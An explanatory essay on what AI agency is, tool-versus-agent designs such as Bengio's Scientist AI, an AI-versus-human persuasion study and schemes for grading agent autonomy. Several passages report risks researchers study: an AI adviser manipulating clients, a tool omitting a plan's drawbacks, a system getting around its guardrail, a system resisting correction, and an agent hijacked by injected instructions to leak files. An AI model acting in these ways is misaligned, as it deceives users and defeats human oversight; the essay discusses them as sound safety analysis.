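In *Agents without Agency*, Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick argue that agency is a status that people grant one another, and sometimes grant to things, when they hold them accountable for their actions. They think it is a mistake to search for agency inside a system. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, it makes no sense to call AI systems "increasingly agentic".

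Their evidence comes mostly from anthropology and sociology. In some languages, such as Samoan, grammar can mark whether a speaker regards somebody as the agent of an event, so researchers can observe who counts as an agent, to whom and in what situation. In one study of ChatGPT, some users saw the chatbot as an agent and others did not. California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate. Withdrawing permission changes what a car is allowed to do without changing anything inside it.

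Timaite and Castelle also reviewed six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six included control over behaviour and the ability to organise it towards an end. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included accountability, since in his work an agent may owe another agent a favour. Timaite and Castelle suspect that calling AI systems "agents" suits companies, which could blame the "agent" for harm their own product caused. To show how far AI systems are from being full participants in social life, they ask whether anyone would accept a gift from an AI agent and feel obliged to give something in return.

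This is convincing about accountability but less so about agency as a whole, because people can be wrong about what they treat as an agent. Sailors who blamed a storm on an angry god held something accountable, but that didn't help them predict the weather. Regulators deciding whether to license a driverless car need to know how it behaves in traffic, which doesn't depend on their decision. Even the framework that Timaite and Castelle borrow from linguistic anthropology has two parts, accountability and flexibility. Flexibility covers the capacity to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react, all of which researchers can study in a machine.

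### A test that leaves experience out

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, propose a way to find agents by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of choosing actions if those actions affected the world differently. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a company that sets a price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

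Their simplest example has a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

- stepping right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
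- stepping left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

So it should step right. Now the experimenter changes the rules and gives the mouse enough trials to learn them. If the cheese is usually on the left (q = 0.1), the two figures swap and the mouse should step left. They also swap if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25. The mouse then does best by stepping away from the cheese, because it will usually slip towards it. A mouse passes the test if it changes its habits in these ways and fails if it always steps right, even if it gets the cheese most of the time under the original rules.

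The same method can separate goals from means. If the experimenter arranges for the cheese to arrive wherever the mouse ends up, changes to the ice should stop affecting the mouse's choice, which would show that position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and his co-authors require the mouse to be "aware" of a change only in the sense that it has had the chance to learn about it.

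A thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room falls below 20 degrees. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room gets cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They conclude the same about most game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process would produce a different player for a different game, but the player is usually fixed once training is over.

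They wrote before coding agents were in common use, but the test is easy to apply to one. Suppose a user asks the agent to change the greeting on a web page, which normally means editing a settings file. An experimenter has secretly changed the program to ignore that file and read the greeting from a database. The agent edits the file, reloads the page and finds the old greeting. A reasonably good agent will then search the code, find the database and change the entry there, whereas a script written to edit the settings file would keep editing it. The agent has changed its actions because their effects changed, so it seems to pass.

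However, the numbers that make up the model stay the same throughout. One could say that the model has a fixed rule for turning text into more text, and that it produced different commands only because it received different text. In that case, it is no more adaptable than the game-playing program after training. One could also treat each command as a decision and the growing record of results as how the system learns, in which case it does adapt. The second description is more useful for predicting what will happen to the web page, but nothing in the test itself determines which description to use.

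A simple system can pass the test. A thermostat with a few extra lines of code could try the device both on and off and keep whichever setting brought the room closer to 20 degrees. It would cope with the cooler, and nobody would think it was conscious. Anyone who wants to reserve the word "agent" for conscious beings would therefore have to reject this criterion, not just dispute whether particular machines meet it.

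Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt had suggested in an earlier paper with other colleagues that a system recommending online content would have no incentive to manipulate people's opinions if it maximised the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Using the method, Kenton and his co-authors found that this depends on how developers obtain the user model. If they fit it to records of how people responded to past recommendations, a change in how easily people are swayed will change the model and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, whether or not it felt anything. In its current form, the method wrongly classes a person and a robot as one agent when they share exactly the same goal.

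### How much depends on the observer

The difficulty with the coding agent is a general one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making several choices that the system itself does not settle, which the paper calls a reference frame. Its definition of an agent is close to the biological one but does not require self-maintenance. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper then argues that each of these properties depends on the frame.

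The boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick, in an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. The boundary of a coding agent might include only the model, or also its harness. Jiang (2019) showed that in reinforcement learning, an agent's best course of action can depend on where one draws this boundary.

Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes an observer includes. For example, an observer who leaves out the wrecking ball that hit a wall might describe the wall's fall as its own action. "Discovering Agents" (Kenton et al.) acknowledges the same limit in its method, since leaving a variable out of the causal model can change which of the others appear to be decisions or goals.

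Goals are the hardest case. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the description "wants the room at 20 degrees". A mathematical version of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers have to add a principle for choosing between possible goals, such as a preference for simple ones, and the behaviour doesn't determine which principle to use.

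Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that maps each input to an output responds differently to different inputs, but its mapping never changes. Abel and colleagues conclude that such a program is adaptive in one frame and not in another, which is the puzzle about the coding agent.

Abel and his co-authors describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They may go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a passenger on a train has good reason to use the ground when working out the arrival time. Similarly, someone deciding whether to connect an agent to company files has good reason to treat the model, harness and permissions as one system, because together they determine what happens to the files. Abel and his co-authors mention usefulness, following Dennett, as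 one possible principle for choosing a frame.

Frame-dependence is a problem for anyone who thinks agency and consciousness are the same thing. Most people believe that whether a creature is in pain is a fact about the creature, and that nobody can change it by redrawing a boundary. If that is right, and Abel and his co-authors are right about agency, then agency and consciousness must be different properties.

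### What the answer changes

Whether an AI system is an agent in the philosophers' sense matters less for predicting its effects than for deciding what people might owe it. The usual way to become a moral patient is to be conscious. Long, Sebo and their co-authors argue that there may be a second way, which they call robust agency. They set the bar well above a thermostat and describe three levels:

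1. Intentional agency is the capacity to set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. Reflective agency adds the ability to endorse or reject those attitudes, for example by wanting not to want something.
3. Rational agency adds the ability to judge whether one's beliefs and actions are justified, and to adopt principles.

They argue that AI companies have a reason to prepare because there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon have robust agency and that robust agency is enough for moral status. They do not claim that any existing system has it, and they concede that the agency route is more controversial than the consciousness route.

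The obvious objection is that nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing. A chess program that loses has failed at its aim, but it is hard to see how the loss is bad for the program. Formosa and colleagues similarly hold that a moral patient must be able to register consciously that something has promoted or frustrated its interests, although this need not be pleasant or painful. They think there could one day be artificial agents that deliberate about right and wrong, in a limited way, but to whom nobody owes anything.

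Long, Sebo and their co-authors reply that someone may benefit from getting what they want whether or not they experience it. Many philosophers think that people can be harmed after their death. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them after Kafka died. If Brod wronged Kafka, he did so without causing him any distress.

This example only partly supports the reply. Kafka never experienced the frustration of his wish, but he was conscious when he formed it, and that may be why it still counted after he died. It doesn't follow that a wish would count if whoever had it had never experienced anything. Some philosophers do go that far, and think an animal with desires would deserve consideration even if it could not feel pain. The argument from respect doesn't depend on welfare. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, people owe rational agents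 respect because those agents can act on principles, not because they can suffer. But some contemporary Kantians base moral status on sentience.

The objection seems stronger than the reply, but not by enough to rule out the agency route to moral status. Long, Sebo and colleagues think that even a 2% chance of creating moral patients would justify modest precautions, such as assessing systems for signs of consciousness and agency. Frame-dependence also complicates the agency route. If moral status rests on agency, and agency depends on where an observer draws the boundary, it is unclear whether a company that runs its sales agent a thousand times a night has one possible moral patient or a thousand.

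## Can AI have as large an effect without being an agent?

People who say that agency matters most for AI's impact are usually comparing it with sentience, but if their claim is true in general, a system that only answers questions should also change the world less than an equally knowledgeable system that acts. This is far from obvious, since a correct explanation of how to cure malaria would be very valuable even if people had to carry out every step themselves. Some researchers think AI developers should build systems that only answer questions and leave the acting to people.

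### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of a tool, Google Maps. The software scores routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and Karnofsky saw no reason for the software to trick anybody.

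*Tools versus agents* distinguishes the two kinds of system by what they do after the same calculation. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then shows the user the calculation, including the action's likely consequences and other actions that would score well. An agent carries out the action. Suppose the request is to prevent human suffering and the calculation produces two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a person reading a tool's output would choose the second.

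*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* notes that Karnofsky thought this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). But his safeguard works only for plans that people can judge. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary might omit a plan's most important drawback. Gwern adds that people check answers less as they come to trust the tool.

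*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extended the idea from one tool to many. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, argued that AI development produces services, such as translation or engineering design, and that agents are one product among many. He thought researchers were wrong to picture advanced AI as a single mind with goals. On his account, services could eventually cover almost everything, including the development of new services, so AI research could speed itself up through many specialised systems without a central self-improving agent. Drexler still expected plenty of risks, including addictive applications and services that make dangerous agents easier to build.

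Drexler also argued that if developers optimise an AI adviser for outcomes, it may learn to manipulate its clients, because the outcomes depend on whether they follow its advice. An adviser that estimates what would happen if the client took each option has no such incentive. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

### How Scientist AI would work

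*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general question-answerer called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a founder of modern deep learning. The paper is a research plan and does not report a finished system.

It defines agency by three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts images and merely fits its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers count one category double. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Bengio and his co-authors argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control,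 so removing any one should prevent most disasters of that kind. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only output probabilities.

It has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories about what caused the observed data and weights them by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The last term favours simple theories, and halves for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The second part, the inference machine, answers a question by averaging over the theories:

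P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories of how a new drug works fit the trial results equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state. The second theory therefore gets a quarter of the first one's weight, which makes the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The first theory implies a 1% chance of liver damage and the second a 60% chance. The machine's estimate of the risk is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.128, or about 13%. A system that used only the more likely theory would have given 1%. Nobody can list every theory, so developers would train a neural network to approximate this weighted average.

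Language models learn what people write, including their lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the drug is safe" as an observation with different possible causes, such as the drug actually being safe or the writer wanting to sell it.

Bengio and his co-authors have several reasons to expect this design to avoid the dangers of agents. Training fits the system to fixed data and never rewards it for changing the world. Each properly posed question has one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. It keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot store a long-term plan. A theory that included a hidden agenda would also take longer to write down, which would lower its prior probability. Ten extra bits would lower it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Predictions can still fulfil themselves, since a forecast that one candidate will win may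 help that candidate. To avoid this, users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

Most of these guarantees apply to the ideal system, which a real network would only approximate. A theory that fitted the data 1,024 times better would also cancel the ten-bit penalty. Bengio and colleagues expect that plotting would instead make predictions worse, because it would use up computing power needed for prediction, but they say the question needs more research. They also acknowledge that the methods for generating theories had so far worked only on short theories in particular fields.

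### Why tools might become agents

Gwern thinks tools will lose to agents in the market, partly because people are slow. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If a job needs ten minutes of computing and ten minutes of human review, making the computer ten times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11. Review then takes up 91% of the time, so the incentive to drop the reviewer grows as the machine improves.

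The human reviewer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

YouTube, for example, used to rely on software that predicted which video a user would watch next. It replaced this with a system trained by reinforcement learning, which took account of the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern quotes the work's lead author as calling this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because it could "lead the users toward a different state". This is the kind of adviser Drexler warned about, and it replaced the earlier software because it worked better.

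There is now a market for AI agents, as the spread of coding agents since 2025 shows. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that AI companies build agents because their users want them. But people still use chatbots in enormous numbers, so Karnofsky's default has not disappeared.

Gwern also argues, as Chai and Railton do, that acting makes systems more intelligent. An agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also seek out the data it needs. Recordings of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that studied only those recordings could hardly learn to grip anything. An agent can try a movement, see how close it came and try a better one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by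 playing against itself.

These examples are good evidence about games and robot arms. Elsewhere Gwern stretches "action" to include a network selecting which parts of its input to process, which every modern chatbot does without acting on the outside world. Language models also learned a great deal by predicting fixed collections of text, so learning by acting is not the only route to intelligence.

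A tool might also recommend that its user let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of a user who asks for the best plan that fits their resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at carrying out the plan than anyone the user could hire.

The tool doesn't have to recommend anything, either. A short program could run it in the same loop that turned a text predictor into the sales agent. The program would repeatedly ask the tool what a skilled person would do next, carry out the answer, and add the result to a growing record. The question supplies the goal and the record supplies the memory, even if the tool has neither of its own.

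### Bengio and colleagues' reply

Bengio and his co-authors accept that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way. Their technical safeguard is a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates the probability that an answer will lead to harm and blocks the answer if that probability is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 5%, for example, it would block a plan to sell the drug with the 13% risk of liver damage. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the system it checks, or that system might get around it.

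This works only if whoever runs the system leaves the guardrail on. A person with their own copy could remove the guardrail and write the loop in an afternoon. Bengio and his co-authors say that technical measures are not enough without laws and international treaties.

They have a better answer to the claim that only agents can seek out data. Scientist AI could propose the experiments that would most reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right, and people would run them. It would get much of the benefit of choosing its data without preferring any particular result. How much slower this would be than using an agent depends on the experiment. A week of human review hardly matters in a clinical trial that takes years, but computers play practice games of Go so quickly that human review would make self-play useless.

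They do not dispute that the market favours agents, and say that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only solution and hope it will be easier if people can get many of AI's benefits without agents. If companies build agents anyway, Scientist AI could check the actions those agents propose. The proposal is about what people should build, so it is compatible with Gwern's forecast of what they will build if nobody stops them.

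### Protein structures

AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this without making plans, using tools or having preferences about how people use its predictions. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Bengio and colleagues call protein folding the best-known case of specialised AI advancing science.

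This refutes the claim that AI needs agency to have large effects. But scientists still have to choose which proteins to study, and people still have to make the drug and test it in patients. Gwern's point about slow steps applies here too. If finding the structure took 10% of a drug project's time and AlphaFold made it instant, the project would still take 90% as long. An agent that also designed the molecules and ran the laboratory could speed up far more of the project, but not the years of waiting to see whether patients get better.

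### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can affect people more directly, by changing what they believe. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

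In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, for a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. Afterwards they rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best human persuaders could win £1,000, though the random laypeople were not eligible.

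| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected in a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The margin of error on each lead is about 1.5 points either way. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

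The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it sent 294 words almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were very poor at telling when their partner was making things up. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from producing a lot of plausible information quickly, which has little to do with agency.

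In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, against 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nor was there any detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid to hold long conversations with strangers, which most voters would not do for a political campaign.

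The AI had very little autonomy in these experiments. It did not choose the issue, the side or the general strategy, and the researchers recruited its audience. But it did have a goal, to change someone's mind, and it adapted its replies to that person over several turns. By Bengio and colleagues' definition it had some goal-directedness and very limited affordances, so persuasion is weaker evidence than AlphaFold for what a system with no goals can do. (They also list tailored propaganda among the possible misuses of Scientist AI.)

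An agent could take over the researchers' role by finding people to talk to, starting the conversations and coming back when the effect wore off, although nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. A popular chatbot doesn't need to do any of this, because hundreds of millions of people start a conversation with one every week.

### Which effects need an agent

A rough test is what would happen if people stopped acting on a system's output. AlphaFold's predictions or a plan from Scientist AI would go unused, but an agent with access to a company's bank account could keep making payments until somebody noticed. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost about $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. The software was hardly intelligent, but it placed orders faster than people could work out what was wrong.

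An AI without agency can still have enormous effects if people use its discoveries, forecasts and designs, or change their opinions because of what it tells them. It could also give someone a recipe for a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues list this danger among the possible misuses of their own non-agentic system, so taking away an AI's agency would not make it safe in everyone's hands. Replacing whole jobs does require agency, because the savings disappear if a person has to carry out every step. So does the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues fear most, in which a system pursues a goal despite people's attempts to correct it.

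Agency is therefore a poor guide to the size of an AI system's effects, but a much better one to how quickly they will arrive and whether anyone will have a chance to stop them.

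## How is the agency of a deployed system described and graded?

Someone deciding whether to connect an AI system to a company's files, or let it drive on public roads, needs to know what it could change there and who could stop it. Calling the system "an agent" doesn't help much, because people use the word for everything from customer-service chatbots to driverless cars. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed grades. Most of these schemes grade concrete things, such as what a system's tools can affect and when it has to ask permission, rather than agency itself, which some anthropologists would say can't be measured.

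### Four separate grades

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades a system's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately and calls the result an agentic profile. Efficacy is how much the system can change its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is how difficult a goal the system can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. The paper adapts its autonomy levels from those the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars.

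| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; a person directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; a person stays ready to take over | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
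| 3 | Does most tasks alone; a person gives input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances; a person oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Creates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

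Efficacy combines two judgments. One is whether the system's impact within its environment is minor, intermediate or comprehensive. The other is whether that environment is simulated (a game that someone can reset), mediated (the system affects the real world only through people who act on its output) or physical. If we number each of these from 1 to 3, all the grades for systems that act follow one rule:

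efficacy = impact + environment − 1

A system that only observes gets 0. A robot with a minor impact on the physical world gets 3 (1 + 3 − 1), the same as an AI adviser with an intermediate impact through the people it advises (2 + 2 − 1). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these numbers as a rough guide and expect some uses to need different weights.

The three environments leave out live digital systems, and a fourth category for them would help. When an agent sends a payment or deletes a database, the effect is real and may be permanent, even though no person carries out the action and no robot moves anything.

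In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded the agency of four systems, including ChatGPT-3.5, the original chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could operate a browser and other software; and Waymo's driverless taxis.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
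| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves but can affect only a Go board. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy, because it drives without human control and its actions on the road can be impossible to undo, but it only drives. Adding up the grades would put the car just ahead of Claude, 14 to 13, and hide the difference between being able to hit a person with a car and being able to write software.

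Some of the grades are debatable. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 for goal complexity, which requires breaking a goal into subgoals, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that it lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex requests. Another reviewer could easily have given it a 2, the same grade as AlphaGo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that nobody yet has a consistent way to measure the four properties. One way they suggest measuring goal complexity is to compare the tasks a system can reliably complete with the effort people need for the same tasks.

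A profile describes a deployment, not just a model. Giving a chatbot tools raises its efficacy, and giving it a memory lets it pursue longer-term goals. Building a model into a service with hundreds of millions of users also raises its efficacy, even if the model itself doesn't change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing each deployment regularly.

Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality are graded separately because each calls for a different precaution. High autonomy calls for continuous monitoring and a way to override the system, and high efficacy calls for stricter safety requirements. Goal complexity affects whether anyone can check the work. A company can compare an AI's summaries with human ones, but it is much harder to tell whether a long plan made the right trade-offs. Generality affects who should write the rules, since a driving regulator can cover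 a Waymo car but no single regulator covers everything a general-purpose agent might do.

### The user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade only autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. They name each of their five levels after the user's role and illustrate them all with the same request, model, tools and computer. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

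1. Operator: the user plans the research and opens the websites. The agent suggests search terms, or summarises a report when asked.
2. Collaborator: they agree on a plan and divide the work. The agent reads reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the user which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable. The user can request changes but can't take over directly.
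4. Approver: the agent chooses the sources, data and methods. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, for instance because it needs a password, or when a consequential step needs approval.
5. Observer: the user can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off, but has no other influence on it.

Developers can choose any of these levels for the same agent, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Requiring approval for every step, as with the sales agent, lowers an agent's autonomy without making it less capable.

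In June 2025, they placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, GitHub's coding agent at level 3 and Cognition's coding agent, Devin, at level 4. Their level 5 examples were research systems, such as The AI Scientist.

They don't think a higher level is always better. Level 1 suits work where mistakes have serious consequences, or where the user wants to learn a skill. Level 4 suits tasks with many small, low-stakes decisions, but users may stop reading what they approve. A user who clicks "approve" every time is in practice an observer, even though the agent is designed for level 4.

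Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The certificate would need renewing if the developer added a tool. Testers would find an agent's level by first running it without any help, then adding more user involvement in each round until the agent reached a set success rate. For example, if the threshold were 80%, an agent that succeeded on 60% of tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% when it could also consult the user would be at level 3.

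This test doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability. With a better model, the agent might need less help and move up to level 4 or 5, even if nobody changed the rules about when it should ask.

### Who controls the program

A third approach looks at how much control the model has over how the software runs. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, describe five levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*.

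1. Simple processor: the program displays the model's output, which has no effect on what the program does next.
2. Router: the model's output decides which of several paths the program takes, all written by a developer.
3. Tool call: the model chooses a function and the inputs to give it.
4. Multi-step agent: the model also decides which step comes next and whether to continue.
5. Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and the program runs it.

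Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase as users give up control, and that nobody should build systems at the top level. A simple processor's mistake is only an inaccurate answer, but a mistake by a system further up the scale can lead it to choose the wrong tool and then make a series of compounding errors. An outsider might also hijack an agent by feeding it instructions to send out confidential files. Their evidence comes from research literature, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, so it is better evidence that risk increases than of how much it increases.

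It is unclear which systems their recommendation covers. In the earlier example of an agent investigating a fall in sales, the model wrote a short program to add up the figures and the harness ran it. Under the table of levels, that makes the agent fully autonomous, even though it couldn't save its changes to the report until the manager approved them. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which the sales agent didn't do. Their recommendation applies to nearly every coding agent now in use if the table's definition is the intended one, but only to agents that nothing effectively confines if the narrower definition is.

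### What a system can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, give each of the company's AI agents one grade for what it can do and another for what the company allows it to do. Most workplaces make a similar distinction, since someone can be able to do a job and still need a manager's approval to do it.

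| Level | Capability | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called | "Hands on": a person calls it for one limited task |
| 2 | Helps people make decisions | "Instructions on": it gives advice and people carry it out |
| 3 | Completes a task that a person has defined | "Eyes on": it acts under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": people set the goal and limits but don't supervise each step |
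| 5 | Runs a whole operation | "Mind off": people only set policies |

A system's capability level is the highest permission level it can have. Reviewers then lower the permission level if they consider the risk unacceptable. If a system is too risky even at level 1, its developers have to redesign it.

One of the company's systems maintains data from sensors on drilling equipment. When an engineer asks it to find and fix gaps in the data, one component finds the gaps, a second reads the logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each component has a capability of 3, but together they can plan and carry out the whole repair, so the system gets a 4. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend grading the combined system.

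ExxonMobil runs the system at permission level 3. A supervisor approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. Zheng and colleagues say it could also run at level 2, where it would identify the gap and recommend a repair job for an engineer to start. The model would be the same and its capability would still be 4, but the consequences of choosing the wrong dates would differ. At level 2, the mistake would be bad advice, which the engineer might notice. At level 3, it would be a bad action waiting for approval, or one that someone would have to undo. At level 4, it could corrupt the data before anyone looked.

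Another system advises oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 reports a year. It has a capability of 3 but may only give advice, because installing the wrong equipment down a well is irreversible. Zheng and colleagues also treat an agent's commands to a chemical plant as irreversible, but not the changes a coding agent saves to a version-controlled project.

The order of the two lowest permission levels is questionable, because a level 1 system can carry out a small task when called, while a level 2 system can only advise. A more serious problem is that nothing enforces a permission that exists only in the model's instructions, so what the system can do depends on its capability and access. The drilling-data system does have limits built into its software, including a cap on repeated cycles, and it checks which user's authority it is acting on.

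### One coding agent on every scheme

The schemes are easiest to compare on a single example, a hypothetical but typical coding agent of 2026 that a developer asks to fix a bug in an online shop. It reads the code, edits files, and writes and runs tests. During the day, it shows the developer a plan, takes comments, and asks before running any command that could affect something outside the project. At night, it works unattended on an isolated copy of the project. The developer can read the log or stop the run, but doesn't answer questions, and reviews the changes in the morning.

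The grades below come from applying each scheme's definitions to this invented agent.

| Property | Daytime, supervised | Overnight, unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (0–5) | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy (0–5) | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Goal complexity (0–5) | 4 | 4 |
| Generality (0–5) | 3 | 3 |
| User's role (1–5) | 3, consultant | 5, observer |
| Control of the program (1–5) | 5, fully autonomous | 5, fully autonomous |
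| Capability (1–5) | 4 | 4 |
| Permission (1–5) | 3 | 4 |

The scales differ most on the daytime agent. Feng and colleagues' scale puts it in the middle because it consults the developer, but Mitchell and colleagues' puts it at the top because it runs code that the model wrote. A regulator using the first scale would see a fairly ordinary product, while one who took the second literally would ban it.

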